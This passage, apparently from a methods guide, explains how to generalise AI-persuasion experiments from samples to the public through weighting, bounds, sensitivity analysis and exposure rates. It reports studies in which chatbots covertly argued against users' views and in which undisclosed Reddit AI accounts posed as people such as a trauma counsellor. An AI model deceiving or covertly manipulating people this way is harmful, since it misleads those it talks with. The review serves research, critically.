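This advice is less reassuring for student studies. YouGov's samples already resemble the public, so weighting them changes little. A student sample needs more correction, which makes the estimate less precise. In the worked example, the correction nearly doubled the standard error.

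Weighting gives researchers another choice to make after they have seen the data. *Developing Standards for Post-Hoc Weighting in Population-Based Survey Experiments* reviewed survey experiments that three major journals published between 2000 and 2015 and found no standard practice for weighting. It recommends that every study report the unweighted effect, and that researchers who also report a weighted one explain how they built the weights. Researchers can go further by committing, before they collect any data, to the traits they will weight on and the source they will use for how common each trait is among the public.

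### When a kind of person is missing

Now suppose the sample contains only the 180 heavy users, for whom the effect is 4 points. The effect on the public is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × the effect on light users. Weighting cannot recover the effect on light users, because the sample contains none.

Researchers can still report bounds, the lowest and highest values that the public effect could take under a stated assumption.

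| Assumed effect on light users | Effect on the public |
|---|---|
| Between 0 and 20 points | 1.6 to 13.6 points |
| Between 4 and 10 points | 4.0 to 7.6 points |
| Between −5 and 20 points | −1.4 to 13.6 points |

Testing another 10,000 heavy users wouldn't narrow the bounds the way it would narrow a confidence interval. It would shrink only the chance error in the heavy users' effect, which adds about 1.8 points at each end.

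The width of the bounds depends on what researchers assume, so they have to defend their assumptions. The evidence that frequent AI users are somewhat harder to persuade gives some support to the second row. The third row allows for the chatbot putting newcomers off, in which case the data can't even show that it persuades the public on average. Student studies usually need bounds of this kind for age and education.

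### Traits that nobody measured

The adjusted estimate of 7.6 points could also be wrong if students differ from the public in a way the researchers didn't record. For instance, people who dislike chatbots may never sign up for a chatbot study, and the estimate would then be too high even with a perfect match on age and AI use.

Researchers can calculate how strong an unmeasured trait would have to be to reduce the public effect from 7.6 points to zero. If the error from AI use is calculated as in Druckman and Kam's simulations, it is the gap in heavy use (0.5) times the difference in effects (6 points), or 3 points. The unmeasured trait would have to cause an error about 2.5 times as large. If the trait were 50 percentage points more common among students, for example, people who had it would need to move 15.2 points further than people who didn't.

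*Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results* (2022) sets out formal versions of this calculation. A robustness value is the minimum strength an unmeasured trait would need to change the conclusion, and benchmarking compares that strength with the strength of the traits researchers measured. In one example from *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026), a trait would have to be twice as strong as age to reverse the result. A trait's strength here combines how much it affects who takes part with how much it affects the treatment effect. *Sensitivity Analysis when Generalizing Causal Effects from Multiple Studies* (2025), which adjusted for traits such as mothers' age and education, found that an unmeasured trait would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong as the measured ones to erase the estimated effect.

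These comparisons are reassuring only if the measured traits are important. Students vary so little in age that age may hardly seem to matter in their data, and an unmeasured trait could then easily be "twice as strong as age."

There is also evidence that unmeasured differences matter in practice. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) examined how well results from some sites predicted results at others. Adjusting for participants' measured traits did not fully explain why sites differed, and ranges calculated as if this adjustment were enough missed the new site's result too often. The paper proposes using the measured differences between two groups as a guide to how large the unmeasured ones might be, and this method gave reliable ranges that were still fairly narrow.

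### How different the public would have to be

Sometimes nobody has good figures for the target population, or researchers and their critics disagree about what it should be. A method by Devaux and Egami, available as the R package *exr*, can still be used in these cases because it needs only the experiment's own data. It finds the population most like the sample among those in which the average effect would be zero.

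In the worked example, the average effect would be positive in any mix of heavy and light users, because the chatbot moved both groups towards its position. Suppose instead that it moved heavy users 6 points towards its position and light users 2 points away. The average effect would then be zero in a population with 25% heavy users, since 0.25 × 6 − 0.75 × 2 = 0. A critic who doubts that the chatbot would move the public towards its position on average would have to argue that at most 25% of the public are heavy users.

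The software summarises the required difference as a score from 0 to 1, where a higher score means a more robust result. It gives benchmarks of 0.14 for random-sample surveys and 0.57 for MTurk samples, but none for students. Its documentation uses data from a well-known job-training experiment, whose participants had an average age of 24.5 and an average of 10.3 years of education. The effect would vanish in a population with an average age of 23.0, an average of 9.8 years of education and some other small differences, which gives a score of 0.35.

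That score treats the estimated effect as exact. Once the software allows for chance error, the score drops to 0, because the effect's 95% interval already reaches zero in the original sample. The same will happen to any small study without a clearly significant effect. The method is also limited to mixtures of the kinds of people who took part, so a student study could get a high score because it included nobody who would have resisted the chatbot.

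### Treatments, outcomes and settings

In *Elements of External Validity*, Egami and Hartman (2023) distinguish four things that can change between a study and the situation researchers care about: the people, the treatment, the outcome and the context. Weighting students by age and AI use addresses only differences in the people.

Estimating the size of an effect elsewhere requires strong assumptions, but testing whether it would have the same sign requires weaker ones. To test the sign, researchers deliberately vary the people, treatments, outcomes or contexts. For each variation, they calculate a p-value, which is the chance of a result at least as favourable as the one observed if the chatbot had no effect. They then sort the p-values from smallest to largest and, with five variations, multiply the smallest by 5, the next by 4, and so on.

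| Variation | p-value | Multiplied by | Result | Claim being tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel members at home | 0.001 | 5 | 0.005 | Positive in at least one |
| Students in a laboratory | 0.004 | 4 | 0.016 | Positive in at least two |
| A different issue | 0.010 | 3 | 0.030 | Positive in at least three |
| A different chatbot | 0.030 | 2 | 0.060 | Positive in at least four |
| Signing a petition | 0.200 | 1 | 0.200 | Positive in all five |

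At the usual 5% threshold, the researchers can say that the chatbot's effect is positive in at least three of the five variations. The multiplication is needed because the smallest of five p-values is likely to be small by luck.

The test suits small teams because it doesn't require census data or a list of every moderator. But it supports a conclusion about the public only if the effect on the public lies within the range of effects in the variations. Five variations that all use students at one university would provide little evidence about older drivers who resent being lectured. A variation can also fail the test just because it had too few participants.

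Estimating the size of an effect in a new context is harder, because each study usually provides only one example of a context. In *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026) tried to predict the effect of small loans in Bosnia from experiments in six other countries. Their model had nine terms describing the lending environment, but six countries allow only five independent comparisons. Including more borrowers in each country would have made each country's result more precise, but it would not have added any comparisons.

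Chatbot studies can run into the same problem with only two results. Suppose a five-minute conversation in a laboratory moves people by 5 points, and a fifteen-minute conversation at home moves them by 11. Length and place together account for the extra 6 points, but nobody can tell how much each contributed, so the effect of a five-minute conversation at home is unknown. If the two contributions add up and neither can exceed 5 points in either direction, being at home must add between 1 and 5 points, and a five-minute conversation there would move people by 6 to 10. Boyarsky and colleagues recommend adding such restrictions one at a time and showing how each changes the bounds.

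### Weighted results in AI persuasion studies

The most useful published example of weighting is Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study. Its main results changed little after weighting by age, sex and education, but the weights didn't cover AI use, trust in AI or interest in politics.

Such traits can matter a great deal. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 American election. Participants rated how likely they were to vote, from 0 to 100. The table compares participants whose chatbot supported their own candidate with those whose chatbot supported the opponent. The last column shows what the effect would be in a hypothetical population where 70% of people were less than certain to vote.

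| | All participants | Less than certain to vote | Already certain to vote | If 70% were less than certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump supporters | 2.2 points | 4.0 | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| Harris supporters | 2.1 points | 5.2 | 0.5 | 3.8 |

At least half of each group had already put their chance of voting at 100%, so their answers could not go any higher. In a less committed population, the effect would be about 40% larger for Trump supporters and nearly 80% larger for Harris supporters. Weighting by age and education might not have corrected for much of this. The team split participants this way only after seeing the data, so the exact figures are less certain than the pattern.

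One of the journal's referees asked how well the samples represented American voters and suggested that digital literacy and interest in politics might matter (*Peer Review File*, 2025). To adjust for either trait, researchers would have to measure it in participants before the conversation and find reliable data on it for voters.

### When to recruit new people instead

The effective sample size is a good guide to whether an adjustment is worth making. After adjustment, the result from the 200 students was about as precise as one from 53 randomly chosen members of the public. At the invented price of $30 per person used earlier, recruiting 53 people would cost about $1,600, so a team with that much money should probably recruit them. If 60% of the students had been heavy users instead of 90%, the effective sample size would have been about 171, and adjusting would have lost little precision.

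The team could recruit only light users instead of a cross-section of the public. Adding 68 light users from outside the university would bring the standard error of the adjusted estimate back down to 2.1 points. Doing the same by recruiting on the same campus, where one in ten students is a light user, would take another 556 students. The outsiders would also provide some evidence on whether light users on and off campus respond alike, although with 20 students in the comparison, only a very large difference would be detectable.

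Researchers need a new sample when the original one lacks a kind of person and the bounds are too wide to be useful, or when critics can name a plausible moderator that nobody measured. If the chatbot or the setting has changed, they need a new experiment, but the participants could still be students.

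## From an assigned conversation to everyday use

Suppose a team draws a random sample of adults, all of them agree to take part, and the road-charge chatbot shifts their views by 8 points. The team has solved the problem of who took part, but every participant talked about road charges for ten minutes because the study required it, and hardly anyone does that on an ordinary day.

### Encountering, staying and accepting

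In their 2025 framework, Chen and colleagues treat receiving a message and accepting it as separate steps, a distinction they take from the political scientist John Zaller. With a chatbot, receiving the message means coming across the chatbot and then talking to it for long enough to hear its case. An assigned conversation takes care of both, so it tests only acceptance. For the public as a whole,

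average effect = share who encounter the chatbot × share of those who stay × effect on those who stay

If a campaign sends a chatbot link to 40% of a city's adults, 2% of the recipients have a proper conversation with it, and each of those people moves by 8 points, the average effect on the city is 0.4 × 0.02 × 8 = 0.064 points. Doubling either the chatbot's persuasiveness or the share of recipients who talk to it would double this figure.

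The 8 points may also be the wrong number to multiply by, because it is the average effect on everyone, not the effect on people who would choose to talk. Those who follow the link might move by only 2 points if most already support the charge, or by 12 if most are undecided and curious. Researchers who assign everyone to a conversation can't distinguish these cases unless they also ask who would have had the conversation anyway.

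### Eight weeks with a chatbot

The field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla is the best evidence so far on how much the situation matters. They randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups, each of which used a chatbot for eight weeks.

| Group | Chatbot during the eight weeks | Afterwards | Shift in attitudes | Shift on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert | Argued against the person's earlier view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up | Nothing further | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
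| Overt | Unmodified | One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |
| Comparison | Unmodified | Nothing further | | |

Both effects come from the same pool of participants. Critics who doubt that these people represent the public can question either number, but because participants were randomly assigned to groups, they can't attribute the gap between the two numbers to who took part. Changing the sample, whether from students to a panel or from a panel to a random draw, would not remove a gap of this kind.

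The treatments also differed in openness and in how much argument people heard. Secrecy alone probably didn't make the covert chatbot weak, since in the British labelling experiment, a chatbot was less persuasive when people were told it was meant to persuade them.

The dose could explain much more. If the policy came up in everyone's chats, 0.034 is the effect of eight weeks of covert argument, which would mean that covert persuasion is weak. If it came up for only one person in ten, the effect on those people would be 0.34, about as large as that of the overt conversation. Covert persuasion would then be strong, but the average would be small because most participants never saw the argument. Either way, the average effect on users of this chatbot is 0.034.

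The overt conversation also came last, so its effect presumably had less time to fade. But fading can't explain the whole gap. Even if only 40% of the overt effect remained, which is typical after a month, it would still be 0.14 standard deviations, four times the covert effect.

The covert estimate is compatible with zero. If the three groups were about equal in size and people's first and last ratings correlated at 0.7, its standard error would be about 0.03 and its interval roughly −0.03 to 0.10. The experiment was therefore large enough to rule out a covert effect near 0.36, but not to show that any covert effect existed.

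Most chatbots have no instructions to change anyone's politics. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models told to argue a side with models that simply gave information. Telling a model to argue a side sharply increased its persuasive effect. Informational conversations had no detectable effect, and the confidence interval excluded the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. This suggests that an assigned conversation with a persuasive chatbot differs from everyday use in what the chatbot is instructed to do, as well as in how much attention people give it.

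### The cost of starting a conversation

Chen and colleagues tried to estimate the cost of both steps. In their first experiment, in December 2024, 5,198 people recruited through Prolific talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, watched a three-minute video of a teacher, or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher both argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents.

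On a five-point scale, the chatbot moved people by 0.36 points and the teacher by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. A second experiment, with 5,267 people and three issues, replaced the teacher with campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, and again the chatbot was no more persuasive. Both experiments compared the chatbot with recorded videos, so they don't show how persuasive it would be compared with a person who could reply.

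To estimate costs, the team assumed that either method would shift support for the tuition policy by a lasting 5 percentage points. It then tried three ways of recruiting people to talk to a chatbot.

| How people were recruited | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid advertisement on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| Advertisement on Meta's platforms offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
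| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

The last column is the cost of a conversation divided by 0.05, since a 5-point effect means 20 conversations produce one extra supporter. The team estimated that persuading a voter with ordinary video advertisements costs $100, which makes the chatbot look cheaper.

That comparison depends heavily on how much of each effect the researchers assumed would survive outside the study. They asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey would survive on YouTube, where people can look away. The median answer was 14%, but the team used the lowest, 1%, and assumed that the chatbot would keep its full effect. Here are the results of changing those assumptions.

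| Share of the survey effect that survives | Advertisement | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for the advertisement, 100% for the chatbot | $100 | $48–74 |
| 14% for the advertisement, 100% for the chatbot | $7 | $48–74 |
| 14% for both | $7 | $340–530 |

The advertisement is much cheaper if we use the experts' median. Nobody asked the experts about chatbots, so the last row is only an illustration, but the full 100% seems too generous. Chen and colleagues noticed from the transcripts that people recruited through Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage than those recruited through the advertisements.

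Newer models are better at the second step. Chen, Kalla and Le repeated the tuition experiment in August 2025 with four newer models, which raised support by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a short video. The earlier chatbot had raised it by about 13 points. This improvement multiplies the average effect on the public by only about 1.5, whereas the share of people who start a conversation could easily vary by a factor of ten.

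### Where "73 in 8,000" comes from

People debating AI persuasion have cited the figure that only 73 people in 8,000 were willing to discuss politics with an AI. This matches the results Chen and colleagues report for the advertisement that offered $1. Of the 8,253 users who saw it, 102 sent the chatbot at least one message and 73 sent at least two.

The figure is accurate as a count, but most of the 8,180 people probably scrolled past an advertisement without considering the offer, rather than refusing to talk about politics. A different advertisement, a larger payment or an invitation from a friend might have produced a very different share. The 73 also depends on the researchers' cutoff, since counting everyone who sent a message would give 102.

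The result is still useful as an estimate of exposure. About 0.88% of the people who saw the advertisement had something like a conversation. If the lasting effect of a conversation is 5 percentage points, the average effect per viewer is 0.0088 × 5 = 0.044 points. The team's pessimistic assumption for a YouTube advertisement is 0.05 points. On these figures, the chatbot is a hundred times as effective among people who talk to it, but so few do that its average effect per viewer is slightly smaller than the YouTube advertisement's.

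### Voters in three countries

Lin and colleagues' experiment with pro-Harris and pro-Trump chatbots, published in *Nature*, is probably the best-known evidence that chatbots can influence elections. More than 2,300 Americans each exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. The AEI, a think tank, puts this at roughly four times the average effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters by a little over two points.

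The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where the team repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections. They were larger still in Massachusetts, where chatbots discussed a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs and moved opinions by more than ten points. One plausible reason is that most Americans had made up their minds about Trump long before, while few had thought much about psychedelics. If so, a study of an unfamiliar issue will overstate how persuasive a chatbot could be in a presidential race.

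Outside experts have mostly praised the experiment's design and questioned its setting. Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published alongside the experiment, that in a real campaign people can avoid a persuasive chatbot, and other messages compete with it. According to the journal's press release on Nature Asia (2025), participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them.

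The computer scientist Daniel Gayo Avello listed several limits in Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote*. Participants had volunteered, they knew they were in an experiment with a chatbot, and the researchers didn't measure how anyone voted. He also noted that the effects were smaller in the United States than elsewhere, which limits how far the larger effects generalise but isn't a fault in the design.

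In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one referee suspected that people who agree to spend several minutes with a chatbot are more open to new arguments than people who wouldn't. Another pointed out that a committed supporter who moves from 100 to 98 has conceded very little, and asked how many participants had crossed the midpoint. An average shift of 3 points could mean that everyone moved 3 points or that 6% of people moved 50 points, and only the second would change many votes.

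Walter Quattrociocchi, another of the experts quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, argued that the experiments' estimates of persuasion are probably too low, because they tested one short conversation while real exposure to AI is continuous and cumulative. Velez and colleagues have since tested a version of that idea in their eight-week experiment, and repeated exposure had much less effect than the single conversation. Eight weeks is short compared with years of use, so this doesn't settle the matter, but Quattrociocchi's conclusion now needs supporting evidence.

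### How long effects last

An effect that disappears within days matters only if the conversation takes place just before someone votes, buys or donates. Several teams have contacted participants again to check whether the effect lasted.

| Study | Time since the conversation | Share of the first effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | One month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues, United States | About one month | About a third |
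| Chen and colleagues, average of three questions | Five weeks | 57% |
| Chen and colleagues, tuition question alone | Five weeks | About 40% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Five to ten months | 15% |

The two rows for Chen and colleagues come from the same people, so the choice of measure alone can noticeably change the result. Of the 5,198 people in that experiment, 3,412 returned for the follow-up. If those who had lost interest in the subject were less likely to return, the remaining effect could look larger than it was.

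Effects seem to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If 40% of the effect survived each month, only about 1% would be left after five months. In the 2026 experiments, 15% remained. They used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some people keep the new opinion after the first few weeks.

A study with a follow-up still doesn't reproduce an election campaign, in which opponents would reply within hours. Participants in these studies heard a one-sided argument and then went back to their usual lives, where perhaps nobody argued the other side of a tuition policy. A study could imitate the opponents' reply by randomly assigning half the participants to a second conversation, a week later, with a chatbot that takes the opposite position.

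### Field experiments on Reddit

Two teams have tested chatbots on people who were using Reddit, a large discussion site, for their own reasons, and the teams took opposite approaches to consent.

Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, worked with the moderators of seven communities. They asked people who had posted insults or threats if they would talk, unpaid, with a chatbot about their behaviour. Of about 7,400 people invited, 893 (12%) agreed. The researchers randomly assigned these people to one of several chatbots or to a control group that had no conversation. Because the control group had also agreed to talk, any difference between the groups would be an effect of the conversations on people who accept such an invitation.

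In many conversations, people reflected on what they had done, and some promised to change. But over the next month, their behavior was not statistically significantly better than the control group's. Recording only what people told the chatbot might have led to a more optimistic conclusion. However, each chatbot probably had only 100 to 170 participants, too few to detect a modest improvement. The models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are also now old.

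Getting more people to accept an invitation may not lead to more reflective conversations overall. In the first wave, the message mentioned the person's removed comment, and 20% agreed to take part. In the second, it asked more generally about how they used Reddit, and only 9% agreed. However, 12% of conversations in the first wave included some reflection, compared with 34% in the second. That works out to roughly 2.4 reflective conversations per 100 invitations in the first wave and 3.1 in the second. The chatbots' instructions also changed between waves, so the difference may not be due entirely to the invitation.

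The other team, at the University of Zurich, didn't ask. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses what happened. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the team ran undisclosed AI accounts in a community where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted more than 1,500 comments, some tailored to a user's inferred age, ethnicity and politics. In 43% of the comments, an account claimed an identity or experience it could not have had, such as being a trauma counsellor.

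The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after the accounts had stopped posting. The moderators made it public in April. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level." The team's draft paper was withdrawn from circulation.

The Zurich team's design is attractive because people who don't know they are in a study behave naturally, but it gave them no chance to refuse. Foote and colleagues lost 88% of the people they invited by asking for consent, but that refusal rate is useful evidence about exposure, which the Zurich method couldn't have provided.

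### Has AI persuasion failed in practice?

Tadepalli's main evidence that study results haven't carried over to the real world is the 2026 American midterm elections, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending but lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points. He also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models, in which none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

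Some campaigns used chatbots to hold text conversations with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who was personally against AI but used it to reach more people than his volunteers could. According to Tadepalli, one campaign had replies from only 1.7% of the voters it texted. Of those who replied, 10–20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, whereas conversations in most experiments last about ten minutes.

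Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that chatbots are persuasive. He thinks it is harder to get someone's attention, and harder still to change a view the person already holds.

The table uses the response rates to put rough numbers on this argument. It assumes that everyone who responded had a full conversation and moved by the 21 percentage points that Velez and colleagues measured for their overt chatbot.

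| Setting | Share who responded | Average effect on everyone contacted |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned conversation | 100% | 21 points |
| Unpaid invitation on Reddit | 12% | 2.5 points |
| Campaign text messages | 1.7% | 0.4 points |
| Paid advertisement on Meta's platforms | 0.9% | 0.2 points |

These estimates are generous, because many who responded sent only a message or two, and part of any effect would fade before an election. They support Tadepalli and Simon's main point that few people have the kind of conversations that studies measure.

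The midterm results are weak evidence about how persuasive chatbots are. Even if every chatbot worked exactly as it does in experiments, an effect of 0.4 points would be too small to detect with a polling error of four points. The failure of an AI-generated advertisement is also little evidence of how well chatbots persuade, because the advertisement is a video rather than a conversation. The elections are evidence against the idea that AI already moves large numbers of voters, but they can't distinguish a small effect from none.

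The main reply to the sceptics is that exposure could rise. Campaigns have to persuade strangers to start a conversation, but a company that runs a popular assistant already has its users' attention. Those users may also come to trust it more as it keeps giving them good answers, which is what happened with the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments. A small effect on the average user is less reassuring when one company can reach so many people. If a covert chatbot raised support for a policy by 1 percentage point among 100 million users, a million more of them would support it. Nobody has shown that this would happen, and the true covert effect could be zero.

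The sceptics and their critics are largely answering different questions. An experiment with an assigned conversation measures how persuasive a chatbot can be once it has someone's attention. The harm chatbots do now also depends on who uses them to persuade whom, and how often. A regulator deciding whether to test new models before release needs to know how persuasive they can be, because people's exposure to them may change afterwards. Finding out whether chatbots decided last month's election requires evidence about exposure, which a more precise laboratory estimate can't provide.

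### What each kind of study can show

| Kind of study | Conclusion it supports | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned conversation | How far a chatbot can move people who give it their attention | How many people would |
| Assigned conversation with a later survey | How much of the effect lasts | What opposing arguments would do to it |
| Advertisement or invitation, counting replies | How many people start a conversation | Whether it changes their minds |
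| Random assignment among people who accept an invitation | The effect on willing users | The effect on everyone who ignored it |
| Field experiment in ordinary use | The average effect of that product, including exposure | The effect of other products, or of years of use |
| Election results and reports on campaigns | Whether there was a very large effect | Whether there was a small one |

Even a small study can collect some evidence on exposure. A team with 60 students could assign 30 to a topic and let the other 30 choose between a chatbot that discusses road charges and one that discusses holidays. If six chose road charges, the estimated share would be 20%, with an interval from about 8% to 39%. Students in a laboratory have to talk to one of the chatbots, so the share who would choose to discuss road charges at home is probably lower. The team could also tell participants that they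 can stop at any time without losing pay, and record how long each one stays.
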